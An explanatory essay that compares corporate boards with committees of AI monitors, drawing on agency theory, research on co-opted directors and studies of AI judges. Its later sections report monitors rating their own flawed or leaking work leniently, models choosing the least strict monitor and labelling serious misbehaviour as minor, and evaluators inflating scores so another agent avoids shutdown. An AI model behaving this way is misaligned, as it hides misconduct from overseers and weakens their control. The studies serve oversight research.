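# Can committees of AI monitors do for AI systems what boards of directors do for managers?

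## What boards and AI monitors are for

A company's shareholders elect a small group of people, the board of directors, to oversee its managers. Directors usually meet a few times a year, know less about the business than the managers do, and answer to shareholders who know even less. AI developers have begun to build a similar arrangement. They have several AI models (programs, like the one behind a chatbot, that produce text, computer code or actions in response to instructions) check the work of another model, and they combine the verdicts by vote, averaging or discussion. A model that checks another's work is an *AI monitor*, and several monitors whose verdicts are combined form a *committee*, which many studies call a panel. The model they check is the *overseen model*, the counterpart of the manager.

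Economists and lawyers have spent decades working out how boards fail. How much of that knowledge applies to committees of AI monitors depends on how similar the two are, starting with the problem each is meant to solve.

### The agency problem in one small company

When the founder of a machine shop runs it and owns all of it, she pays the full cost of a finer office than the business needs. If she sells 40% of the shares to outside investors and stays on as manager, each dollar spent on the office costs her 60 cents and the investors pay the rest, so she will predictably spend more.

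Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analysed this kind of case, starting with a manager who keeps 95% of the stock and so bears only 95 cents of each dollar spent on perks. They called this an agency relationship, in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and delegates some decisions to her. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always act as the principal would wish. The resulting *agency costs* have three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (guarantees that she will not do certain things), and the residual loss, which is the value still lost because her decisions differ from those that would be best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling thought conflict over effort was probably more important than conflict over perks, since a manager with a shrinking stake has less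 reason to take on the hard work of finding new ventures.

If the investors expect the founder's extra spending to cut the value of the shop to $950,000, they will pay $380,000 for their 40% instead of $400,000. She ends up with $380,000 in cash and a 60% stake worth $570,000, a total of $950,000. She therefore bears the whole $50,000 loss, though she also gets to enjoy the office. This gives her a reason of her own to accept oversight that would persuade investors to pay more, and Jensen and Meckling's theory helps explain why managers voluntarily hire independent auditors. The result depends on investors forecasting her spending correctly, and if they underestimate it, they share the loss.

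The founder's interests differ from the investors', and she also knows more about the shop than they do. She knows which machines are wearing out and which customer is about to leave, while the investors see the accounts she gives them. They could learn more, but that would take time and expertise, and they left her to run the shop partly so that they wouldn't need either.

### What a board can do, and what keeps directors honest

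The standard account of how a board helps comes from Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), which splits any decision into four steps. Suppose the founder wants a new $200,000 lathe. She proposes it (initiation), someone approves it (ratification), she buys and installs it (implementation), and a year later someone checks whether it paid for itself and rewards her accordingly (monitoring). Fama and Jensen called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They hypothesised that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear most of the financial consequences survive by giving management and control to different people. While the founder owned everything, she did not need this separation, and it would have been wasteful because she held all the relevant knowledge. Once outsiders own a large share, a board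 that approves and checks her decisions becomes worthwhile.

To do that job, a board can hire and dismiss the top managers, set their pay, approve or refuse major decisions, and demand information. Fama and Jensen expected a working board to gather information from lower-level managers as well as from the chief executive. In practice, boards rely heavily on what management chooses to present. Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025) note in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* that directors may rely on management's information unless they see red flags, in which case they have a duty to inquire.

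Directors are agents too, so something has to discipline them. Shareholders vote on who sits on the board, and an outside bidder can buy up the shares and replace the directors along with the managers. Directors also have reputations to protect. Fama and Jensen observed that most outside directors hold senior jobs in other organisations, and argued that they use their board seats to show that they are experts in controlling decisions, which is much harder to do if the company they oversee fails. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) traces a line of rulings in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, from the Caremark case to the McDonald's case, under which directors can also be held personally liable for failures of oversight.

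Fama and Jensen thought it natural that, where the system works well, managers themselves nominate the outside directors, because managers know what expertise the board lacks. They may be right, but this also lets managers choose who oversees them, which fits poorly with the rest of Fama and Jensen's account.

### How a committee of AI monitors works

An experiment by Yang et al. (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, shows the usual sequence. The overseen model is a coding agent, which writes and runs software. It has loaded a malicious "skill file" (a set of instructions for a particular kind of task) and leaves a transcript of its work. Three small models from different developers, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, then read the transcript as monitors. Each one judges whether the attack succeeded and must cite lines from the transcript, because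 the instructions forbid verdicts based on what the agent likely intended. The majority verdict stands unless all the lines cited as proof of a successful attack show the agent refusing, in which case a fixed rule overturns it. The researchers then use the results to assess the risk.

Panels of this kind began as a way to grade ordinary model output. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a group of smaller models from different families outperformed one large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. Panels can also combine verdicts in ways other than majority voting and averaging. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies what it calls unanimous juries, which accept a piece of work only when every judge agrees. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes two further designs for checking medical AI.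 In one, the judges exchange reasons before they decide. In the other, a first judge passes uncertain or high-risk cases to a second judge, a specialist or a clinician. This second design works only if the first judge recognises which cases to pass on. *Transect* (2026), a software package for analysing long records of agents' work, can automate such a hand-over. For some classifications, it triggers another review when fewer than 60% of the usable votes support the winning label.

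Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a committee of AI agents in its daily work to review code. When a programmer or a coding agent proposes a change to a program, several agents examine the change and the surrounding code in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, each agent looks for a different class of problem, a further step checks the findings against how the code behaves to remove false alarms, and the system posts the remaining findings in order of severity. A review takes 20 minutes on average. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of proposed changes at the company that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, though this doesn't directly measure how many serious errors the committee catches.

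After the reviews, a person decides whether to approve or block the change, so the committee here monitors decisions but does not ratify them as a board would. A developer can add that step by letting a change through only if the committee accepts it unanimously, as a jury would. Even then, the committee cannot dismiss the overseen model or choose its successor. Nor does it set the training score that rewards some behaviours over others, which is the nearest thing the model has to pay. The developer holds these powers, though it may use the monitors' verdicts when exercising them. The monitors also depend on the developer for information. Anthropic's reviewers can look beyond the change to the surrounding code, but a monitor that receives only a transcript cannot make further inquiries, as a director could by talking to a junior manager. In these respects, a committee of AI monitors resembles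 a company's internal auditors more than its full board.

### The case for the comparison

Several writers had noticed similarities between governing companies and governing AI before committees of monitors became common. Writing after OpenAI's board had removed its chief executive and quickly reinstated him, Tallarita (2023) likened AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, to the main difficulty in governing a company (*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, quoted in Kolt 2026, *Governing AI Agents*). Shareholders can set rules for managers, and programmers can set rules for machines, but neither can foresee every situation the rules would have to cover. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve customer-service tickets quickly and closes them unresolved.

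In *AI Governance as Corporate Governance*, Weitzel matches what AI researchers call alignment with the user to what corporate theorists call agency costs, and alignment with society to corporate purpose. Weitzel also placed AI systems in a multitiered structure borrowed from companies, and reports better control and performance than with a single agent. This is evidence that layers of oversight can help, but it doesn't show whether the upper layer breaks down in the way that boards do.

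O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same resemblance. He builds on the novelist Charlie Stross's remark that corporations are "slow AIs", machines with an overriding instruction to raise profits. Boards ought to restrain corporations, but companies pay directors in stock options, so directors have the same reward function (the quantity that a system tries to increase) as the company they govern. If O'Reilly is right, a diligent and independent-minded board can still judge a company by the wrong measure. A developer who trains monitors and the models they oversee towards the same scores may have the same problem.

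Tallarita doubted that boards would be enough. According to Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, Tallarita wanted AI companies to appoint directors with more varied viewpoints and greater "cognitive distance" from one another, but he also warned that a right to take control of a machine is of little use if nobody can switch it off. His recommendation on directors is much like the practice of drawing monitors from different model families.

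### First objections

Kolt accepts that AI agents create a principal-agent problem but asks whether the usual remedies still work. Pay, fines and disgrace influence people because people want money, freedom and standing. AI agents do not want these things by default, and training them to would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence rather than disloyalty, and bonuses do not fix incompetence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly finds that separate duties, narrow permissions and audit trails carry over from human organisations to AI agents, but that dismissal and liability do not deter them.

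This objection means that much of Fama and Jensen's theory does not apply to AI monitors. They expected outside directors not to collude with managers because collusion would damage the directors' careers. A monitor has no career, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to be honest. It also has no board seat or fee to lose, so it lacks the usual motive to collude. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether monitors favour the models they oversee.

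Another difference is that a developer can copy a trained model as many times as it likes, while a good director can sit on only a handful of boards. A committee of monitors can therefore read every action the overseen model takes, whereas a board reads a summary once a quarter. But a flaw in a monitor is present in every copy of it.

A developer can also test monitors on cases with known answers, which a shareholder cannot do with board candidates. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents make payments they have no permission to make, compared two AI judges with a mechanical check of which forbidden transfers had gone through. Grok 4.6 found 99.1% of them and raised 3 false alarms. Mistral Medium 3.5 found only 64.4%, missing 3,356, and raised 139 false alarms. At one of the benchmark's five levels, the two judges agreed barely more often than chance would predict. A planned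 comparison with human reviewers was unfinished. The judges' results would help a developer choose a monitor for this job, but they are available only because a forbidden payment leaves an unambiguous trace. For misconduct that leaves no such trace, a developer can test monitors little better than a shareholder can test board candidates.

### Capture, information asymmetry and groupthink

*Capture* is an overseer's drift towards serving the party it oversees, whatever the cause. O'Reilly's example is Purdue Pharma, which successfully lobbied regulators to limit the warnings they had planned to give doctors about the risks of its opioid OxyContin. The cause may be money, friendship or gratitude for an appointment. None of these obviously applies to an AI monitor, but a monitor that is lenient towards the model it oversees for some other reason fails its principal just as badly.

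*Information asymmetry* means that the overseen party knows things about its own conduct that the overseer does not. Larcker and colleagues cite a Deloitte study from about twenty years ago that found a surprising gap between the information directors considered important to their company's performance and the information they received. The problem persists with software, even though a developer can record everything a program does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives two reasons: models carry information in internal representations that nobody can yet read reliably, and full monitoring takes so many resources that it defeats the purpose of delegating.

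*Groupthink* is a group's convergence on a view because its members suppress or abandon their doubts. For example, three AI judges might review a chatbot's advice about a child's fever. Two call it safe. The third spots a dangerous dose but changes its verdict after reading the other two explanations. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* identifies this risk of deliberating judges converging on an incorrect judgment. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that reviewers make on the same items more often than chance would produce. They can occur without the contact between members that groupthink requires. Three judges who never communicate can all miss the dose because they all learned from the same faulty reference.

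### Why several reviewers should beat one

The mathematical case for committees dates back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published what is now called the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose that an odd number of voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, that each has the same chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. If that chance is above 50% but below 100%, the majority vote of a group of three or more is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

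If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, multiplying by 3 because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such reviewers, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with nine, 98.0%.

If the same three reviewers must instead approve work unanimously, a faulty piece gets through only when all three err, which happens 0.8% of the time. But only 51.2% of sound work gets through. A developer who fears one disaster more than many delays may accept that tradeoff.

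All of these figures assume that reviewers err independently, meaning that, for a given true answer, one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Three copies of one model that always give the same answer are right 80% of the time, the same as a single copy. Partly shared errors also reduce the benefit of adding reviewers. Suppose that three reviewers all get the same 10% of cases wrong and err independently on the rest, so that each is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is then right 86.9% of the time, and adding more reviewers who fail on those same cases can't raise that above 90%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a real panel of nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones.

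Groupthink and correlated errors thus make the votes less independent. Capture and information asymmetry mostly lower p, each reviewer's chance of being right, and they can do so in the cases that matter, where the overseen party has something to hide. If p falls below one half in those cases, the theorem's conclusion reverses, and each additional pair of reviewers makes the majority less accurate. For example, three independent reviewers who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

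## Directors appointed under the chief executive they oversee

Fama and Jensen expected managers to nominate outside directors. A director nominated this way may owe her seat to the chief executive even if she passes every legal test of independence, with no job at the company and no business tie to it. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) tested in *Co-opted Boards* whether such directors oversee the chief executive less strictly, and most later research on captured boards uses their measure.

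### Counting co-opted directors

Coles and colleagues use data on the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010, covering almost 19,000 company-years. *Co-option* is the number of directors who joined the board after the current chief executive took office, divided by the size of the board. What they call *non-co-opted independence* is the number of independent directors who were already on the board when the chief executive took office, divided by the size of the board. On a board of ten where four directors joined after the chief executive took office, co-option is 0.4. If seven of the ten are legally independent and three of those seven joined after she took office, the other four were there before her, so non-co-opted independence is also 0.4.

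Suppose that three of those four retire and new independent directors replace them. The number of legally independent directors stays at seven, while co-option rises to 0.7 and non-co-opted independence falls to 0.1. Coles and colleagues found this pattern in their data, with the independent share of the board staying near 69% throughout a chief executive's time in office while co-option rose. Co-option averaged 0.47 across all company-years.

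The measure is crude because it includes every director who joined after the chief executive took office, whatever part the chief executive played in choosing them. Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023), in *Searching For Directors*, used a disclosure rule to find out who had first recommended new independent directors. Where companies named the source, it was the chief executive or another executive in 20% of cases, a search firm in 44% and a sitting independent director in 30%. But companies named no source for 74% of the appointments, and those with an embarrassing source had the most reason not to disclose it. A chief executive can also influence the choice of a director whom someone else recommended.

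### Dismissal, pay and investment

Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues treated any departure before the age of 60 as forced. Such departures occurred in 2.5% of company-years. They estimated that, at the average level of co-option, a return ten percentage points worse relative to the market over the previous year raised the chance of a forced departure by about 13% (a sensitivity of −1.33). When co-option was one standard deviation higher, at about 0.79, the same difference in return raised the chance by only 5%. With a fully co-opted board, it raised the chance by 1%.

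This result concerns how closely dismissals follow performance, not how many failing chief executives kept their jobs. In the same regression, forced departures became more common as co-option rose, even after poor returns. Much of that increase is probably an artefact, because co-option starts low when a chief executive arrives and climbs until she leaves, so at any one company the year of departure tends to be a year of high co-option.

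Pay also rose with co-option, by 7%, or about $345,000 a year, for each standard deviation. It was 22% higher with a fully co-opted board than with no co-opted directors. The chief executive's wealth did not become more dependent on the share price, and may have become less so, so the higher pay can't be justified as compensation for greater dependence. The evidence on investment is weaker. Capital spending rose by 3% of its average level for each standard deviation of co-option, but the effect was not statistically significant when Coles and colleagues compared companies within an industry instead of comparing each company with itself over time. They could not tell whether the extra spending was wasteful.

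The share of legally independent directors explained little about chief executives' pay or how closely their dismissal depended on performance. Coles and colleagues split that share into directors appointed under the sitting chief executive and those who were there before her. When more independent directors had been appointed under her, pay tended to be higher and dismissal depended less on performance. The opposite was true when more of them had been there before her. The legal count combines the two groups, so these opposite patterns largely cancel out. The directors who had hired the chief executive were the stricter overseers, although one might have expected them to defend their choice.

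Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that a chief executive's tenure predicts, since her power may grow with her years in office for other reasons. In a separate test, they adjusted for how long the directors had served, since new directors may be lenient only because they are still learning the business. Their results held up in both tests.

### Why success buys a friendlier board

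*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) uses a bargaining model to explain how a board could effectively monitor a chief executive who helps to choose it. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) restates the model in plain terms.

A chief executive runs the company for a while, and the directors use the results to revise their estimate of her ability. They can replace her, or keep her and negotiate over her pay and who joins the board. The board then decides whether a further look at her ability is worth the effort. If what it learns is bad enough, it fires her. A more independent board is more likely to take that look. She wants a less independent board because she enjoys being in charge and a further look can only endanger her job.

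A chief executive with excellent results is hard to replace, so the directors have to concede money or independence, while one with poor results has nothing to bargain with. The directors give up independence more readily than money. Each extra dollar of salary costs a full dollar, but the directors regard their present level of independence as about right, and a small move away from the best level does little damage. If the damage grows with the square of the distance, for example, one step does 1 unit of damage, two steps do 4 and three steps do 9.

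Hermalin (2003), in *Trends in Corporate Governance*, used a related model to derive a second reason to watch a successful chief executive less. In an example, a typical replacement would score 0 for ability, and the directors put the incumbent at 1. If they evaluate her again, they get a new score as reliable as their existing estimate. They average the two and fire her only if the result is below 0, which requires a new score below −1. If each estimate has a standard deviation of one point, the chance of that is 7.9%. If they had first put her at 2, the new score would have to fall below −2, and the chance would be 0.2%. Since another evaluation would almost never change their decision, sensible directors would stop evaluating her, even if they felt no loyalty to her.

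Graham, Kim and Leary tested the bargaining account in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, using data from 1920 to 2011. Board independence rose when a new chief executive took over and fell the longer she stayed, and it fell faster after good performance, as the model predicts.

The model also offers an innocent explanation for part of what Coles and colleagues found. A talented chief executive obtains both higher pay and lighter oversight, so the two will appear together even if neither causes the other. Hermalin therefore calls the correlation spurious. Coles and colleagues could partly address this, because stock-exchange rules of 2002 made some companies add independent directors, which raised co-option for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's talent. In that test, the effect on pay remained strong, the effect on dismissal was only marginally significant, and the effect on investment was not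 significant. Talent therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the higher pay, but it could still explain the results for dismissal and investment.

### Directors who already agreed

We can't tell from a director's starting date whether she is lenient out of gratitude or because the company picked someone who already thought well of its managers. In *Hiring Cheerleaders*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012) studied directors whose earlier opinions were on record. These directors had been sell-side analysts, who publish advice for brokerage firms on whether to buy a company's shares, and they later joined the boards of companies they had covered. The rules counted them all as independent. Of the recommendations these future directors had made, 82.0% were "buy" or "strong buy", against 56.9% for other analysts. They had also performed worse than their peers as analysts, so it is hard to argue that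 the companies were simply hiring the best-informed people.

Few directors are former analysts, so the gap between these two percentages is a poor guide to the size of the bias on other boards. But it shows that a company can get a friendly overseer through selection alone, without any later favour or friendship. The same could happen with AI monitors, since someone has to select them too.

### What investors lose when a director dies

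Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, studied how share prices react when a director dies suddenly. A company may appoint or remove a director because it is in trouble, so share prices around those events are hard to interpret. A sudden death is unrelated to the state of the company, and the shares should fall afterwards if investors valued the director's work.

Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen (2008) described the method in *The Value of Independent Directors*, an early draft of the study. They searched newspapers and company filings for directors who had died and found 698. They kept only deaths that came without warning, such as those from heart attacks, strokes and accidents, and excluded deaths from cancer, suicide and complications of surgery. For each company, they estimated how its shares normally moved with the market and treated any departure from that around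 the time of the death, called the abnormal return, as the effect of the death. For example, if the market rises by 1% and a company that usually moves in step with it falls by 0.5%, the abnormal return is −1.5%.

The published study covers 229 sudden deaths between 1994 and 2007, of which 108 were of independent directors. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011), shares fell by 0.85% on average after an independent director died, or about $35 million for the average company in the sample. When the sitting chief executive had appointed the director, the return was 1.8 percentage points higher. In the draft, which used a somewhat different sample of 270 deaths, shares fell by 1.48% when the independent director had joined under an earlier chief executive, and did not react when the current one had made the appointment. Investors apparently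 expected to lose little from the death of a co-opted director, which fits the findings of Coles and colleagues, who used an entirely different method.

Independent directors might be more capable than insiders. To separate ability from independence, Nguyen and Nielsen looked at 30 directors who sat as outsiders on some boards and as insiders on others, and compared the companies each left behind. According to the passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Rah Firm Board Outsiders*, share prices in this comparison fell by about 5% when a company lost an independent director. Ability cannot explain the drop, because the comparison involves the same person in both roles, though 30 people is a small sample for so large an estimate.

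Although sudden deaths occur at random times, companies don't choose their directors at random. If Hermalin and Weisbach are right, friendly directors are more common under successful chief executives, who need less oversight. The death of a friendly director might then cost investors little, however diligent the director was. Share prices also can't separate the value of a director's oversight from that of her advice and contacts. Fogel, Ma and Morck, in *Powerful Independent Directors*, found that the sudden death of an independent director reduced a company's value significantly only when the director had been well connected. They attribute this to well-connected directors' better access to information and greater credibility in challenging managers. A director who is independent of the chief executive but knows little may therefore not be worth much to shareholders.

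### Whether friendly directors do harm

A chief executive who expects to lose her job after one bad year has good reason to avoid research that might fail. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links co-option to more innovation, mainly through co-opted directors who are legally independent. It too finds that dismissal and pay depend less on performance where there are more such directors, but it treats this as a benefit because it protects managers who take risks. Preliminary results from Coles and colleagues had also hinted at a benefit, since a company's market value relative to its assets rose with co-option where research and company-specific skills mattered most.

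Adams and colleagues describe a model by Almazan and Suarez in which a weak board is better for a similar reason. A chief executive can improve the company's prospects through effort she would rather avoid. Later, an opportunity may arise that requires someone else to run the company. A strong board can use that opportunity to threaten her with dismissal and push down her pay, whether or not she made the effort. She foresees this, so she doesn't make it. A weak board can replace her only if she hasn't made the effort, so she makes it to protect her job.

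This defence of friendly boards requires somebody to notice when a board has become too patient with its managers. An outside bidder might, but Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, find that co-opted boards put up defences against such bids. A company that protects its managers from both the board and bidders has few ways left to find out whether its long-term projects are any good. Miah and Hasan also link co-opted directors with higher executive pay and poor financial performance.

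All these comparisons are limited because companies choose their boards. Adams and colleagues illustrate the problem with two firms, one with a large board and weak results, the other with a small board and strong results. If the first firm needs its extra directors because it faces harder problems, shrinking its board would worsen its results, even though the comparison suggests the opposite. Similarly, a company may have a co-opted board because it needs directors who work well with a particular chief executive. Comparing a company with itself over time, as Coles and colleagues do, removes only the differences between companies that stay constant.

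Donald Bowen looked for a cleaner comparison in the same exchange rules. Some companies could comply by reclassifying existing directors as independent, while others had to bring in new people, and he argues that chance largely determined which companies had to. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?*, he reports that the companies that only reclassified directors did significantly better afterwards than those that brought in new ones, and that the share of their investment that went to research and acquisitions was 28.3% higher. He concludes that boards with few independent directors had mostly suited their companies and that replacing insiders lost valuable knowledge, though he grants that the reclassification was partly for show.

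Bowen's result is evidence against the view that a board full of insiders is a captured board, but it is weaker evidence that co-option is harmless. The companies that did worse had lost experienced insiders and filled the seats with directors appointed under the sitting chief executive, which is why Coles and colleagues could use the same rules to test co-option. Either change could have hurt the companies, and Bowen's comparison does not separate the two effects.

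## AI monitors that favour the model they oversee

An AI monitor can be lenient even though, unlike a co-opted director, it doesn't owe its position to anyone. The monitor may be checking its own work, or text much like its own. Its training may have made it less likely to give a verdict that harms someone. Or somebody may have chosen it because it is lenient. Developers can easily reduce this leniency by showing the monitor the work in a new conversation, but this mainly helps when the monitor is checking its own work.

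### The same work in two places

The easiest way to check an AI agent's work is to ask the agent. After it writes some code, for example, the developer can ask in the same conversation whether the code is correct. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed everything it needs to answer. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much checking this way biases the model's answer.

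Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate the same piece of work in different positions in a conversation. In the baseline, the work appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, it appeared as something the model had produced in its previous message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply. They call it *self-attribution bias* when a model rates the work more favourably in either of the last two formats than in the baseline. Because the work doesn't change, its quality or style can't explain the bias. They tested models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025, and found the bias in all of them, though not on every task.

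One task was to judge whether code was correct. The models wrote patches, or small code changes, to fix real software faults from a collection called SWE-Bench. Khullar and colleagues picked faults that a weaker model had failed to fix, and ran each project's tests to find out which patches worked. They measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones using the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two working patches get ratings of 9 and 7, and two broken ones get 8 and 3. Of the four pairs, only the 7 and the 8 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

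GPT-5 rated its own patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared as its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Out of 100 pairs of one working and one broken patch, the number ranked in the wrong order thus rose from about 1 to 8 and 11. The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of broken patches more than its ratings of working ones; raising all the ratings equally would not have changed their order.

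The format alone doesn't explain the drop. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Telling a model who wrote the code also made little difference. Khullar and colleagues showed models identical insecure patches in fresh conversations and told each model that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. If that holds generally, a developer gains little by hiding the author's name while leaving the work in the same conversation. But it may not, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels do shift judges' verdicts.

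The bias also affects judgments about safety. In one set of tasks, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments telling the model to introduce a security hole, and kept only the patches that contained one. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the monitor's own work. In a simulated email account, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were five to ten times as common as those in the other direction. Letting a model reason more before it answered did not consistently reduce the bias.

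Developers could easily miss this bias because they often test monitors on stored examples that another model produced. A monitor can score 0.99 on such examples and then do worse when it checks its own live work.

The experiments used short tasks and simple prompts, so they don't show how large the bias is in an agent that has been working for hours. It is also unclear whether a monitor must have produced the work itself to be biased. In 200 computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails and fake virus warnings, the model rated actions from a fixed set, and its ratings still shifted when the actions were presented as its own.

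### Do judges prefer their own answers?

A monitor might favour a model's work because of the text itself, even when it reads that work in a fresh conversation. Researchers call this *self-preference*, and usually test for it by having a judge choose between its own answer and another model's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* describes two rival explanations. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models that were better at recognising their own writing also preferred it more strongly. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) attribute the preference to familiarity, because judges favour text they find easy to predict, which includes their own.

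Most of the self-preference that these two explanations address may not exist. A strong model often picks its own answer because that answer is better. A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this second problem by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time, and prefers the other model's wrong answer 36% of the time. At most 4 of the 40 percentage points are then favouritism, and the judge's uncertainty accounts for the rest. In reproductions of four well-known studies, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. With the control in place, 44% of the experiments should have shown no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

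*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) also found no favouritism, in a check that was part of a study of a different question. A Qwen model wrote a true description of a conversation and up to eight false variants, and a judge had to find the true one from a text describing another model's internal state. A larger Qwen judge scored 0.605 on a measure that works like the AUROC, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a judge from another family, scored 0.615. The Qwen model that wrote the descriptions didn't beat DeepSeek as a judge either. But this check is weaker than it seems, because the same Qwen model wrote both the true and false descriptions, so a judge that favoured Qwen's prose had little reason to prefer the true one.

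Some favouritism seems to remain after these corrections. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), one earlier study adjusted for answer quality and still found that judges favoured models from their own family, and another found that they favoured models that behave like them. A developer who can afford a monitor from a different family therefore has some reason to use one. The evidence for self-attribution bias is stronger, because Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of identical work, so they didn't have to correct for quality.

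### When a model can choose its monitor

Managers often have some say in who joins the board, but an AI model normally has no say in who monitors it. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave a say to four models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6. They used 150 tasks that tempted a model to misbehave. In 50, a maths or science problem came with a hint, to test whether the model would simply go along with it. In another 50, the hint looked like leaked material. In the rest, a user asked for advice and the model had access to stored facts about the user, such as age, that might bias its recommendation. GPT-5 then read each whole session, including the model's written reasoning, and judged whether the model had misbehaved and how seriously.

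While working, a model could report its own misbehaviour by opening a channel to a monitor. The model had to name the type of misbehaviour, rate its severity, quote the evidence and explain why it had chosen this monitor over the alternative. When reporting was optional, the models reported on average only about 16% of the cases in which GPT-5 had found misbehaviour.

Golchin and Wetter raised that figure, but the additional reports were of little use. When the instructions required at least one call to open or close a channel, the rate rose to about 87%. When the model's evaluation depended on making a call, it rose to about 147%, so the models were also reporting cases where GPT-5 had found nothing wrong. GPT-5 rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high in severity, but the models described 474 of these as low.

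When reporting was optional, the models made too few calls to show which monitor they preferred, so the evidence comes from the conditions that required or rewarded calls. When offered one AI monitor and one human monitor, most of the models strongly favoured the AI. Their stated reasons were that it was more efficient and less of a burden, though the tools' descriptions mentioned neither quality.

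To test whether the models were looking for leniency, Golchin and Wetter replaced the single human monitor with three whose descriptions differed only in rank: a junior, a senior and a lead. Among the humans, the junior received the most calls, the senior far fewer and the lead almost none. The two DeepSeek models still preferred the AI monitor, but gpt-oss-120b moved most of its calls to the junior human, and Kimi K2.6 did the same in the two kinds of task that used hints. Golchin and Wetter concluded that the models were choosing whichever monitor seemed least strict.

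That conclusion is based on job titles. The tools only confirmed that a call had gone through, so the experiment did not measure how strictly any of the monitors would have judged a report. An employee with a small problem would also take it to a junior colleague before going to the head of the department, and these models described nearly all their problems as small. They may therefore have chosen a monitor to suit the low severity they had already reported. In another condition, the first two calls to the model's preferred monitor failed. When one AI and one human were available, the models most often tried the AI and then turned to the human (42% of runs), so they did not avoid humans entirely.

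Whatever the models' motive, serious cases would have been labelled minor and sent to a junior reviewer. Training may make this worse. Golchin and Wetter cite an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which models that had learned to exploit flaws in their scoring also came to prefer lenient graders.

### Higher scores for a colleague facing shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026), Potter and colleagues tested evaluators whose verdict could get another model shut down. In one task, a model scored 20 answers from another AI agent at a fictional company. Under the company's rules, an agent scoring below a threshold would be shut down, and the researchers had designed the answers to fail. In another task, the model had to grade a year of financial results from A to C. The results showed steady losses, which called for a C, and a C would trigger the shutdown.

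The evaluators inflated the scores of failing agents to keep them running, although their instructions did not tell them to protect anyone. They knew only their history with the other agent, which a file summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons to mark wrong answers as right after working out that this would lift the score above the threshold.

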